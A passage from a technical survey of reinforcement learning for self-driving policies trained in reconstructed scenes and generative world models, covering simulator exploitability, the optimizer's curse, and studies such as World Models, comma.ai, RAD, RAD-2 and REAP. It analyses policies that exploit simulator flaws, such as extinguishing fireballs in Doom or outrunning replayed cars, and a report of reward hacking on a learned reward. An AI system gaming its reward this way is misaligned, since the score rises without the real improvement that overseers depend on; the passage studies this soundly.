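The policy can make the right decision here even if the simulator isn't very accurate. Merging looks worse than waiting once the simulated crash rate exceeds one in 21, so the simulator has to show about 48 per cent of the crashes. If it showed 86 per cent, like the Wisconsin model half a second before impact, merging would have a value of −0.81 and the policy would wait.

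An engineer who knew that the simulator was missing crashes could instead raise the crash penalty, which would have to go from 20 to more than 110. But where the simulator shows crashes at the correct rate, that penalty would make the policy refuse any merge with a crash risk above 0.9 per cent, while the intended reward allows up to 4.8 per cent. The car might then wait at the end of many slip roads instead of merging.

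These numbers are only an illustration, because Vista's 9 per cent comes from 100 assorted crashes and nobody has measured the figure for merges. Vista also often avoided the crash by making the ego vehicle slow down or stop. If the simulator counted all those cases as waiting, merging would still appear better, with a value of 0.72.

### Rankings that reverse

A policy that merges with probability $q$ has an expected return of $-1.1q$ on the road and $+0.81q$ in the simulator, so every change that improves one makes the other worse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition on this kind of reversal. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

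$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

This is a property of the simulator. Whether training reaches the worse policy also depends on where it starts and how it searches.

The paper proves that when a policy's action probabilities can vary continuously, the simulator must rank some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The only exceptions are when the two rankings match exactly or when one of them rates all policies the same. The rankings therefore can't differ only through ties, such as the simulator giving the same score to two policies that perform differently on the road. This is because if different small changes improve a policy in the simulator and on the road, some small change will improve it in one and make it worse in the other. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, so these reversals can occur even among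 policies that drive well.

Many of these reversals will be too small to matter. The paper therefore also asks when a simulator can be wrong by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in both directions, so that $\pi$ is better by more than $\varepsilon$ on the road and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is impossible as long as $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no greater than a "safe horizon":

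$$\tfrac12\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}+1+\varepsilon\Bigr)$$

If the engineer tolerates reversals of up to one step's full reward and $\delta$ is one in 1,000, the safe horizon is about 33 steps, or 3.3 seconds at ten steps a second. A ten-second horizon with the same tolerance would require a $\delta$ of about one in 10,000. If the engineer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible return, a $\delta$ of one in 900 is enough for ten seconds.

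Such figures are hard to use for driving, because $\delta$ is the error in the simulator's worst state. A renderer that makes a lorry disappear from one angle is completely wrong there, so $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$ steps, however good the simulator is everywhere else. The theory also assumes a finite number of states and actions. It explains why small average errors are no guarantee, but it can't be used to certify a simulator that generates video.

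### Choosing the luckiest error

A simulator's errors can mislead a policy even if they don't inflate scores on average, because choosing the highest score tends to select an option whose error raised its score. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their main example, in which every option has a true value of zero and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of three scores averages 0.85, and the highest of ten averages 1.54.

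A policy has many more than ten ways to drive through a junction. For $n$ options, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the expected highest error as roughly

$$\bigl(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n)+0.942\bigr)^4$$

standard deviations. For 100 equally good manoeuvres this comes to 2.5, so the winner looks 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, although the errors average zero. For a million manoeuvres it is 4.9.

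Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the winning manoeuvre's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best manoeuvre, whose score is correct on average, and the winner's true value can't be higher than the best manoeuvre's.

Picking the wrong manoeuvre does no harm if all 100 are equally good, but it does if some are worse. Suppose there is also a safe manoeuvre with a true value of 1, which the simulator scores correctly because the recordings contain plenty of examples. The other 100 are unusual and have a true value of 0, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of their scores will be about 2.5, and it will almost always beat the safe manoeuvre's. Since simulators tend to be least accurate where data is scarce, a search for the highest score tends to favour manoeuvres that are rare in the data.

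Independent errors are close to the worst case, though, because positively correlated errors weaken the curse. Two merges that start a tenth of a second apart use nearly the same images and traffic, so the simulator will probably get both wrong in the same way. The curse is also weaker when the options really differ. With three options spaced three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is almost zero.

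Reinforcement learning repeatedly tries actions and makes those that scored well more likely, so it favours errors that happen to raise the score, just as choosing from a list of 100 manoeuvres does. Repeating a rollout averages out random variation in the traffic, but not a fault in the simulator, which is present every time.

### An agent that put out fireballs

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase "model exploitation" became established after two works, one by Janner and the other Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). *World Models* contains the best-known example, which uses a version of the video game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can only dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

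Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. They then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the world model. They used an evolutionary method, which tries many variants of the controller and keeps those that survive longest.

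In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. No movement has this effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually fails because it visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller also received the world model's internal memory as input, so it could learn how its movements affected that memory. A player who sees only the screen would find this much harder.

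To address this, they made the world model more random. The model predicts a set of possible continuations with probabilities, rather than a single next frame, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how often it draws the less likely ones. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
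|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller got a nearly perfect score in the world model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The world model almost never generated a continuation in which a monster fires, so any movement was safe and the controller didn't need to find a trick. Similarly, GAIA-1's videos got stuck in a loop when it always chose the most likely code.

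At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in the simulated one. Randomness makes a trick such as putting out fireballs unreliable, because the trick needs the model to respond to particular movements in a particular way. Too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn, which probably explains the lower score at 1.30.

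The remedy was easier to apply in Doom than it would be in driving, for two reasons. Ha and Schmidhuber could compare temperature settings by playing the real game, where dying does no harm. Their world model had also learned from thousands of games in which fireballs flew and players died, so a higher temperature could make it generate fireballs again. A driving model trained on recordings that nearly all end safely has learned from few crashes, so more randomness might make its traffic erratic without making it dangerous in realistic ways.

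### Shortcut learning at comma.ai

The clearest published case of shortcut learning in a driving simulator comes from comma.ai, the company behind openpilot. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained steering policies in two simulators built from recorded drives.

The older simulator uses reprojection, much like the counterfactual repair tested in CARLA. It turns a recorded frame into 3D points, projects them into the camera's new position and fills in the gaps. The method treats the scene as static, so other drivers don't react when the simulated car swerves towards them, and it gets reflections and headlights wrong at night. The images also get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded position, so comma.ai usually keeps it within four metres.

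That last fault gave the policy its shortcut. In training, the right action for a displaced car is nearly always to steer back towards where the human drove, so anything that reveals the displacement also reveals the right action. The policy was supposed to judge its position from the lane markings and the edge of the road, but the artefacts also changed with the displacement, and Goff and colleagues found that the policy used them to predict the action. They don't report how much this affected its driving. Reprojection artefacts don't appear on a real road, or in simulation when the car is exactly on the recorded path. A policy that relied on them could drift towards the kerb on a real road without correcting, because the images would have no artefacts, as in training when no correction was needed.

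Better image quality alone wouldn't necessarily remove the shortcut, because the policy can use even faint artefacts if they reliably appear with the displacement. A heavy blur that is the same in every image, however, would give it no information about the displacement.

Goff and colleagues dealt with the problem by restricting what the policy can learn from an image. Their policy consists of two networks. The first turns images into a list of numbers, the features. It learns to predict lane lines, road edges, the car in front and the ego vehicle's future path. The second takes the features from the last two seconds and outputs the steering curvature and acceleration. During training, they add random noise to the features, which limits the information that can pass from the first network to the second. A single feature with signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR}$ can carry at most

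$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$$

bits. If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, that is one bit. The total limit is roughly 700 bits, less than a tenth of what GAIA-1's tokens use for one image (576 tokens of 13 bits each). The first network has to spend this small budget on whatever helps it predict lanes, edges and cars, and there should be little left for the texture of an artefact.

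But the limit applies to artefacts and lane markings alike. Recording a displacement of up to four metres to either side, to the nearest ten centimetres, takes fewer than seven bits. The shortcut could easily fit into 700 bits if the first network's training in any way favoured passing it on. The limit might also remove rare but important details, such as a child's legs visible under a parked van.

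### Learning to recover

The newer simulator is a generative world model with 500 million parameters, trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. It generates five frames a second, each 256 by 128 pixels. To limit drift, Goff and colleagues added noise to the past frames in 30 per cent of the training examples, much as HelloWorld's developers did.

Both simulators need a source of correct actions for a car that has left the recorded path. Goff and colleagues use what they call future anchoring. Besides the past two seconds, the world model receives one second of the recording from a few seconds later and predicts a path that leads there. If the policy has drifted half a metre to the left, the path brings it back to where the human driver ended up. Without the future frames, the predicted path didn't return from a bad position, perhaps because people rarely drift that far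 and the recordings contain few recoveries. The policy learns to choose the anchored model's action from past images alone. This is close to DAgger, with the anchored model as the expert.

Anchoring also affects the video. In one example, the traffic light turns green because the later frames show the car driving on. This does limited harm when the policy is only learning to steer. But anchoring would work badly for reinforcement learning, because the video would tend toward the same successful ending however poorly the policy drove.

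The world model didn't fully reproduce the car's movements either. In 1,500 rollouts, Goff and colleagues moved the simulated car smoothly half a metre to one side over five seconds and used a second network to estimate its position from the video. The car moved in the right direction, but less than half a metre. If, for example, the video showed a shift of 40 centimetres and the training target corrected for 50, the policy would learn to steer back 25% too strongly for what it sees. Part of the shortfall may be measurement error, because the second network misplaces lane lines by an average of 16 centimetres even in real video. Random errors would largely cancel over so many rollouts, so the error would have to be systematic to explain much of the shortfall.

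### From MetaDrive to the road

Goff and colleagues compared three policies. The first learned off-policy, meaning only from recorded human driving, and the other two learned from their own driving in one of the simulators. They ran the closed-loop test in a third simulator, MetaDrive, whose scenes are computer graphics. The policies had to settle into a sensible position in the lane after starting slightly out of place, and to complete lane changes.

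| | Recordings only | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane changes passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest open-loop error, meaning error on recorded drives, but failed most of the driving tests. The open-loop ranking of the three policies was almost the reverse of their ranking in the driving tests.

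MetaDrive has no reprojection artefacts, so a policy that needed them to find its position should have failed to return to the lane. The policy trained with reprojection passed all 24 tests, which suggests that it had learned to use the road. But Goff and colleagues report no run without the 700-bit limit. The limit may have stopped the policy from relying on the artefacts, or the policy might have passed these fairly simple tests without it.

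comma.ai then deployed both simulator-trained policies in openpilot. Over about two months, it collected data from 500 users, who made 47,047 trips with the reprojection policy and 40,026 with the world-model policy. The reprojection policy was switched on for 48.1 per cent of the distance and the world-model policy for 52.5 per cent. The policies controlled only the steering. A conventional cruise control system set the speed using radar and a detector for the car ahead, and a human driver had to supervise throughout.

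This is much more real driving than most research policies get, and it shows that people found both policies usable. It is weak evidence about safety, because Goff and colleagues give no figures for crashes or driver interventions. The small difference between the policies could also have other causes, such as the kinds of trips people made with each.

The policy was trained by on-policy imitation, not reinforcement learning. Its own actions determined what it saw next, but it learned only to copy the anchored model's action in each situation and received no reward for how the drive turned out. The shortcut arose because training favoured using any artefact that helped the policy predict that action. The policy had no incentive to steer towards places where the simulator wrongly showed a good outcome. The study is therefore evidence about shortcut learning, but it does not show whether a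 700-bit limit would help prevent model exploitation. A policy could exploit the merge in the earlier example using only one bit of information, whether there is a car beside it. Developers of reinforcement learning systems rely on other protections, such as subtracting reward where the model is uncertain.

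## What do policies learn from reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes?

RAD, a system from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese driving technology company Horizon Robotics, lets the policy learn from its own crashes, unlike comma.ai's imitation training. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe RAD as the first system to train a camera-based driving policy by reinforcement learning in scenes made with Gaussian splatting.

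### How RAD trains a policy

The policy first trains on 2,000 hours of expert driving on real roads, learning to locate lanes and other road users and then to imitate the drivers. For reinforcement learning, the team picked 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and reconstructed each one separately. They used 3,968 for training and kept 337 for testing. In these scenes, a kinematic bicycle model moves the ego vehicle, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements.

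Each action covers half a second. The policy picks one of 61 sideways movements, from 75 centimetres left to 75 centimetres right, and one of 61 forward distances, from zero to 15 metres. It picks the two separately, so it has to learn 122 options instead of 3,721 combinations.

The reward consists entirely of penalties. The policy receives one, and the rollout ends, when the ego vehicle:

- overlaps the labelled box of a moving road user;
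- overlaps the Gaussians of a static obstacle;
- is more than two metres from the nearest point on the human driver's path;
- points more than 40 degrees away from the human driver's heading.

A crash usually results from decisions made some time before it, so the training method has to spread the blame backwards. The policy has an extra output, $V(s)$, that estimates the return still to come from state $s$. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better or worse things went after step $t$ than this estimate:

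$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

With RAD's settings, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the weight is multiplied by 0.855 for each step back in time. If the policy did not predict a crash, the action five steps earlier receives 46 per cent of the full penalty and the action 20 steps earlier receives 4 per cent.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With $\rho_t$ as the action's new probability divided by its old one, it maximises the average of

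$$\min\bigl(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)$$

The clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than about 10 per cent for steering, or 20 per cent for speed, in one round of updates.

Gao and colleagues compute separate advantages for steering and speed. The penalty for hitting a moving road user affects only the speed choice, and the other three penalties affect only the steering. This simplifies learning, but the policy can learn to brake for a wall or steer around a moving car only from the human recordings, not from its crashes.

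### Mixing reinforcement with imitation

During this last stage, RAD alternates between reinforcement learning in the simulator and imitation of real recordings. Gao and colleagues tried several mixes of the two and compared RAD with VADv2, an earlier policy trained only by imitation. The collision ratio is the share of the 337 test scenes in which the car hits something.

| Training (reinforcement steps : imitation steps) | Collision ratio | Average distance from human path |
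|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 m |
| 2:1 | 0.137 | 0.274 m |
| 4:1 | 0.089 | 0.257 m |
| 8:1 | 0.125 | 0.323 m |
| Reinforcement only | 0.143 | 0.345 m |
| VADv2 | 0.270 | 0.273 m |

The policy crashed in about 77 scenes after imitation alone and in about 30 after training with the 4:1 mix, a difference too large to be chance. The "3× lower" collision rate in the paper's abstract is a comparison with VADv2. Compared with RAD's policy before reinforcement learning, the rate is 2.6 times lower. The choice of 4:1 over 8:1 is less certain because it is based on a smaller difference, 30 crashes versus 42. Gao and colleagues describe no separate set of scenes for choosing the mix, so the reported collision rate of 0.089 is probably a little too low.

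This result depended on both PPO and four auxiliary training terms, one for each penalty, that indicate which way the policy should change its action. With PPO but without these terms, the collision ratio was 0.249, slightly worse than with imitation alone. With the terms but without PPO, it was 0.187. Much of what the policy learned therefore depended on hand-written rules, such as steering right when an obstacle is on the left.

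The nine published measures also don't include how far the car gets. A car that stops on the recorded path breaks none of the four rules unless something hits it, so some of the safety could come from excessive caution, although imitation presumably keeps the car moving. On HUGSIM, openpilot avoided collisions partly by stalling.

Imitation might also reduce shortcut learning, because the policy keeps seeing real photographs while it trains on rendered images. But if the network can tell the two apart, it could drive differently on each, and only a test with real images would reveal this.

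### Keeping close to the recorded path

Rollouts end after a crash or a large deviation because, as Gao and colleagues found, the reconstruction typically produces noisy sensor data after such events, which harms training. The position and heading limits therefore restrict training to the part of the scene where the images are good enough.

Penalizing the policy for straying from the human driver's path seems to reduce collisions. The collision ratio rose from 0.089 to 0.151 without the position penalty and to 0.166 without the heading penalty. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from better images and how much from staying near a path that a human had driven safely.

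Two metres is still a generous limit for image quality. In the NeuRAD tests by Lindström and colleagues, detections from real and rendered images already agreed much less at that distance. RAD uses a different renderer, and its developers don't report how well perception works near the two-metre limit.

The limit is tight for driving, however. If a lorry blocks the lane and passing it requires a 2.5-metre detour, the policy can practise this only where the human driver also went around. Otherwise the manoeuvre ends in a penalty, even if it was safe. RAD can learn to adjust its speed and make small corrections to its path, but it can't discover a different route through the scene.

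### Accelerating away from the car behind

The auxiliary term for moving road users is the part of RAD that depends most directly on log replay. Let $\Delta\pi^{dec}$ be the total probability the policy gives to going slower than it did, and $\Delta\pi^{acc}$ the total probability of going faster. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{dc}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat A^{dc}_t\; f\,(\Delta\pi^{dec}-\Delta\pi^{acc})\bigr]$$

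where $f$ is 1 if the collision is ahead and −1 if it is behind. Gao and colleagues explain that a collision ahead should make the policy favour braking, and a collision from behind should make it favour acceleration. (For this to work, training has to minimise the term, whereas it has to maximise the PPO formula. The paper simply adds the two, so one of them presumably gets a minus sign in the code.)

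Accelerating to avoid being hit from behind is sometimes right on a real road, for example when a car merges too slowly in front of a lorry. But if the policy brakes for a pedestrian at the kerb and a replayed car runs into it from behind, the training term shifts probability from braking to accelerating, even though a real driver behind it would probably have slowed down.

RAD's design suggests that its policy learns to respond to a flaw in its simulator, but Gao and colleagues report no such effect and don't say how many collisions came from behind. The imitation steps also work against it, because human drivers brake for pedestrians. When the team removed this term, the share of scenes in which the car collided with a moving road user rose from 0.080 to 0.125, so the term clearly helps in the test. But the test also uses log replay, where getting away from a car that can't brake counts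 as a full success.

### Faults shared by training and test

The 337 test scenes were new to the policy, so memorising streets doesn't fully explain its improvement. But the test scenes use the same renderer, traffic rule and collision check as the training scenes. An error in any of these doesn't lower the policy's score, and learning to exploit it can raise the score.

If 20 of the 77 crashes after imitation learning involved a replayed car hitting the ego vehicle from behind, a policy that learned only to outrun those cars would crash in 57 scenes. Its collision ratio would fall by 26 per cent, but it would be no safer on the road.

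A later paper, *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how serious this might be. It compared RAD with other policies on 256 different reconstructed scenes and also counted the collisions caused by the ego vehicle's own mistakes.

| Policy | All collisions | Ego vehicle at fault | Other collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADv2 | 0.422 | 0.199 | 0.223 |
| RAD | 0.281 | 0.113 | 0.168 |
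| Senna-2 | 0.269 | 0.077 | 0.192 |
| RAD-2 | 0.250 | 0.078 | 0.172 |

The last column is the difference between the first two. RAD had a third fewer collisions than VADv2 here, compared with two thirds fewer in its original test. This shows that the size of the improvement depends on the test. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the scenes and the policies' training data were different.

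RAD reduced at-fault collisions by 43 per cent and other collisions by 25 per cent, so outrunning replayed cars can't fully explain its lead. Still, about 60 per cent of its remaining collisions were not its fault. Replayed cars that can't brake are an obvious source of these, though the paper doesn't list the causes.

### RAD-2: shifting the map instead of drawing images

RAD-2, from the same two institutions, avoids rendering during most of its reinforcement learning. Its policy, like RAD's, turns camera images into an overhead grid of features, a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map. The simulator, called BEV-Warp, takes this map from the recording and shifts and rotates it to match the simulated car's position. If $\mathcal P^{ref}$ is the recorded pose and $\mathcal P$ the simulated one, the map moves by

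$$\mathbf M=\mathcal P^{-1}\,\mathcal P^{ref}$$

For example, if the simulated car is two metres to the left of the recorded one, a van recorded three metres to the right appears five metres to the right.

This is much less work than rendering images for several cameras, and the features come from real photographs, so the policy can't learn from rendering artefacts. In one example, Gao and colleagues shift the map by 10.7 metres in one direction and 2.4 metres in the other, and a detector still finds cars and lanes in the correct places.

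But shifting a map can't reveal anything the recorded cameras missed. If a van hid a cyclist from the recording car, the cyclist's features stay missing when the simulated car drives past the van. The shift may also leave a blank strip beyond the edge of the recorded map. A policy could infer its displacement from the width of the strip, much as comma.ai's policy inferred it from reprojection artefacts. The paper doesn't test for this. BEV-Warp also works only for policies that use such a map, as its developers acknowledge.

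The policy has two parts. A generator proposes 32 possible paths, and a discriminator scores them and picks one. The discriminator learns by reinforcement learning from groups of four rollouts that start in the same situation. It judges each rollout's reward $r_i$ against the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}$$

If three rollouts score −0.5 and a fourth scores −2.5, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. The developers discard clips in which all rollouts score about the same, because these give the discriminator almost no training signal.

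The generator learns more directly, from examples with corrected speeds. When the simulated car gets too close to a collision, the developers shorten the distance it travels along its path and use the slower version as a training example. When it lags behind with no danger near, they lengthen the distance. These corrections change only the speed, so the generator doesn't learn to steer around obstacles from them.

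RAD-2 also corrects a gap in RAD's reward. One part of the new reward depends on the shortest time to collision during the rollout. Another is highest when the car gets 5 to 10 per cent further than the human driver did, so the policy no longer benefits from stalling. It is unclear whether drivers would welcome a car that is consistently a little faster than the human in the recording.

RAD-2's generator was first trained on about 50,000 hours of human driving. Reinforcement learning then used 20,000 clips of 10 to 20 seconds, half chosen for danger and half for slow progress. ResAD, the imitation policy on which the generator is based, had a collision rate of 0.533 on 512 dangerous test clips in BEV-Warp, compared with 0.234 for RAD-2. The share of slow-progress clips in which the car covered the full distance also rose from 0.516 to 0.736, so RAD-2 didn't reduce collisions by simply stopping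 the car.

The result outside BEV-Warp is weaker. In the table above, RAD-2 crashed in 64 of the 256 reconstructed scenes, compared with 72 for RAD and 69 for Senna-2, and chance could easily explain these differences. The comparison doesn't test direct transfer either, because the team had also trained the discriminator in 1,044 reconstructed scenes.

In BEV-Warp, collisions that weren't the ego vehicle's fault fell from 0.269 with ResAD to 0.142 with RAD-2. The safety reward counts every collision with a recorded road user, whoever caused it, and recorded road users don't react. Some of the drop may reflect defensive driving that would also help on a real street, and some may come from learning to keep pace with traffic that never brakes for the ego vehicle. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

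Gao and colleagues also say that RAD-2 improved "perceived safety and driving smoothness" in real city traffic, but they don't report the distance driven, the number of drives, the number of human takeovers, or any comparison with another policy.

### ReconDreamer-RL: more views and more trouble

*ReconDreamer-RL* (2025) addresses two of RAD's limitations: images are poor away from the recorded path, and traffic only replays the recording. Its simulator uses a video model to repair shifted views, as ReconDreamer does, which should let the ego vehicle move further from the recorded path.

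Before reinforcement learning begins, *ReconDreamer-RL* creates variations of the expert's path and renders what the cameras would have recorded along them. This gives the policy more examples of turning and changing lanes, since most recorded driving is straight. Another component changes the paths of nearby cars to create dangerous situations, both before reinforcement learning and during it, as the policy drives.

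The reported collision ratio is one fifth that of imitation learning methods, with the largest benefit in rare and dangerous situations. This looks better than RAD's threefold improvement, but the two figures come from different scenes and comparison policies. The result also comes from a 3DGS simulator.

Changing the other cars' paths removes the strict dependence on log replay, but it doesn't make those cars drive like people. A component that searches for dangerous situations will produce cut-ins far more often than real drivers do. A policy trained this way could learn to handle emergencies well but become overly cautious in ordinary traffic, and a collision ratio wouldn't measure that excess caution.

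### Parking a real car

Parking gives much better evidence of transfer, because researchers can safely repeat a trial with a real car. *REAP*, by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Horizon Robotics, trained a policy in 3DGS models of five parking sites. The researchers scanned the sites with a handheld lidar and camera device, which takes 10 to 15 minutes for a garage with 100 spaces. Someone on foot can record a site from many more positions than a passing car can, so the simulated car is less likely to need a view that nobody recorded.

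The most demanding site is a mechanical parking slot 2.1 metres wide, with panels on both sides. The car is 1.9 metres wide, which leaves about ten centimetres on each side.

Like RAD, REAP combines imitation with reinforcement learning, but its teacher is a geometric path planner instead of human recordings. Whenever the planner finds a path to the slot, the policy copies its actions with a probability that falls steadily to zero over the first 8,000 epochs. After that, the policy relies on reinforcement learning alone, whereas RAD keeps imitating until training ends. To prepare the policy for a real car, the researchers also randomly varied the exposure, the camera positions and the marked position of the target slot.

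They then trained the same policy in three kinds of simulator and tested each version on 20 real parking attempts, five at each of the four ordinary sites. The mesh simulator used the same scans as the 3DGS one but represented them as conventional 3D surfaces.

| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 79.5% | 0% |
| Mesh | 76.0% | 45% |
| 3DGS | 82.5% | 70% |

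The three policies scored within seven percentage points of each other in simulation, but on the real car one parked successfully 14 times out of 20 and another never did. A high score in the training simulator is evidently a poor predictor of whether a policy will work outside it.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of image quality, because the mesh and 3DGS policies trained in copies of the garages where they were tested, while the CARLA policy trained in CARLA's own garage-like scenes. The difference between nine successes with the mesh and 14 with 3DGS could also be due to chance. Still, the comparison suggests that realistic images are worth the extra computation, which made the 3DGS simulator the slowest of the three.

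In a larger set of 100 real trials, the 3DGS policy succeeded in an average of 75 per cent of attempts at the ordinary sites, with a range of 65 to 85 per cent, and in 55 per cent in the mechanical slot. In simulation, the rates were 83.5 and 70 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the car's control system, which the simulator doesn't model accurately. The policy collided in 15 per cent of real attempts at the ordinary sites and 25 per cent in the mechanical slot, so it is far from ready for customers.

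*ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) starts from REAP's trained policy and adds human help. When the policy fails, the simulator returns the car to an earlier position and a person takes over with a mouse and keyboard. Training then uses failed attempts paired with their successful corrections. The paper compares six methods, each in 200 simulated trials and 20 real ones. Among them, ParkingHIL also learns from human help but doesn't pair corrections with failures, ParkingE2E learns by imitation, and Hybrid A* and Reeds–Shepp curves are conventional planners.

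| Method | Success in simulation | Success with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| ParkingWorld | 88.0% | 80% |
| ParkingHIL | 72.0% | 65% |
| REAP | 68.5% | 55% |
| Hybrid A* | 55.5% | 35% |
| ParkingE2E | 34.0% | 30% |
| Reeds–Shepp curves | 31.0% | 15% |

All six policies did worse in the real car than in simulation, but their ranking stayed the same. Each had only 20 real trials, so policies next to each other in the ranking could easily swap places if the test were repeated, but the overall pattern is good evidence that this simulator can be used to tell a strong parking policy from a weak one. ParkingWorld's real collision rate of 5 per cent isn't comparable with REAP's published figures because it counts near-collisions, which the safety driver identified by the distance to obstacles.

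With human corrections, performance rose quickly at first but could decline if training continued. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy began to overfit to the jerky corrections people make with a keyboard, and that a steering wheel and pedals would help.

### From the garage to the street

Parking is a favourable case for a reconstructed scene because the car moves slowly, the obstacles stand still, and nobody has to react to the car. The behaviour gap therefore hardly matters, and the remaining difficulties are mostly the appearance gap and the car's own physics. The policies also trained and parked at only a handful of sites. Yu and colleagues used the same five reconstructed scenes for training and simulated testing, and REAP's real trials apparently took place in the garages it had practised in. REAP's developers say that unfamiliar outdoor places and moving obstacles need further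 study.

RAD and RAD-2 cover thousands of streets with dense traffic, where many of the outcomes depend on how other people react, but neither paper reports measured results from a real road. For World Engine, Chitta reports a 200-kilometre real-world drive by a policy trained with reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes, but there is no matching drive by the same policy before that training.

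REAP's three-simulator comparison would be a useful model for such a test. A team could drive RAD's policy from before and after reinforcement learning over the same routes, with a safety driver, and count takeovers. Staged braking on a test track, with a second car following, would also show whether the policy has learned to speed up when it should slow down.

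## What do policies learn from reinforcement learning inside generative world models?

A generative world model can simulate streets that nobody recorded, but each simulated second takes far more computation than in a Gaussian reconstruction. Developers have two main options for reinforcement learning inside a generative world model. The model can generate full video, which the policy receives as camera images, or it can predict only the compressed numbers from which the video would be made.

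### Latent rollouts and video rollouts

Those compressed numbers are the latents that GAIA-2 also predicts. A neural network can take latents as input, so a simulator used only by networks can skip the decoder, which produces the frames a person would need to see what is happening.

Predicting latent states instead of video saves a lot of time. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, runs its video model on nodes of four accelerator chips. According to *X-World 1.6*, each node produces a total of 1.28 sets of seven camera images per second across 12 simulations. At that rate, the 10 million steps of the early CARLA policy would take about three months. DreamerAD, a latent system, predicts one frame in 0.03 seconds on a single chip, so 10 million frames would take three and a half days. The comparison slightly favors DreamerAD because it predicts only one camera view, but the difference is still large.

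Training on latents is less flexible than training on generated video, because the policy has to be built around the world model's own encoder. A video model can train any policy that takes camera images. A policy trained on latents could also still learn shortcuts. Latents contain no blurred pixels, but predicted latents may differ from those of real photographs in some regular way, and the policy could learn to use the difference.

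AD-R1, the work that named optimistic bias, uses neither design. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AD-R1 as reinforcement learning on occupancy, a 3D map of which parts of space are filled. It lists the need for 3D labels among the drawbacks of earlier methods.

### A reward that can also be wrong

If a separate program tracks where every car is, a formula can compute the reward from those positions. In a pure latent rollout there are no positions to check, so a second network has to estimate the reward. Its mistakes add to the world model's. With a learned reward $\hat r$ in place of the true reward $r$, the gap between simulated and real return becomes

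$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(e(s_t,a_t)+\hat r(s_t,a_t)-r(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $e$ is again the error in the next state. The policy gains from either kind of error as long as it is positive.

In the earlier merging example, the policy made the right decision if the simulator showed at least 48 per cent of the crashes. Suppose the world model shows 70 per cent of them and the reward network recognises 65 per cent of those shown. Either network would be good enough if the other were perfect, but together they register only 45.5 per cent of the crashes, so the policy wrongly learns to merge.

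XPeng's engineers used reinforcement learning on the world model itself to make its video follow the commanded path more closely. They rewarded the model when the motion estimated by a network like the one in HelloWorld's tests matched the command. *X-World 1.6* reports that optimising this learned reward alone could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure. Adding a second learned reward, for how much people would like the images, made training more stable.

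### DreamerAD: one plan, many imagined futures

Yang and colleagues built DreamerAD from Epona, a model that predicts both video and the ego vehicle's path. Epona needs 100 denoising steps for each frame, which take about two seconds. DreamerAD cuts this to one step, making it up to 80 times faster.

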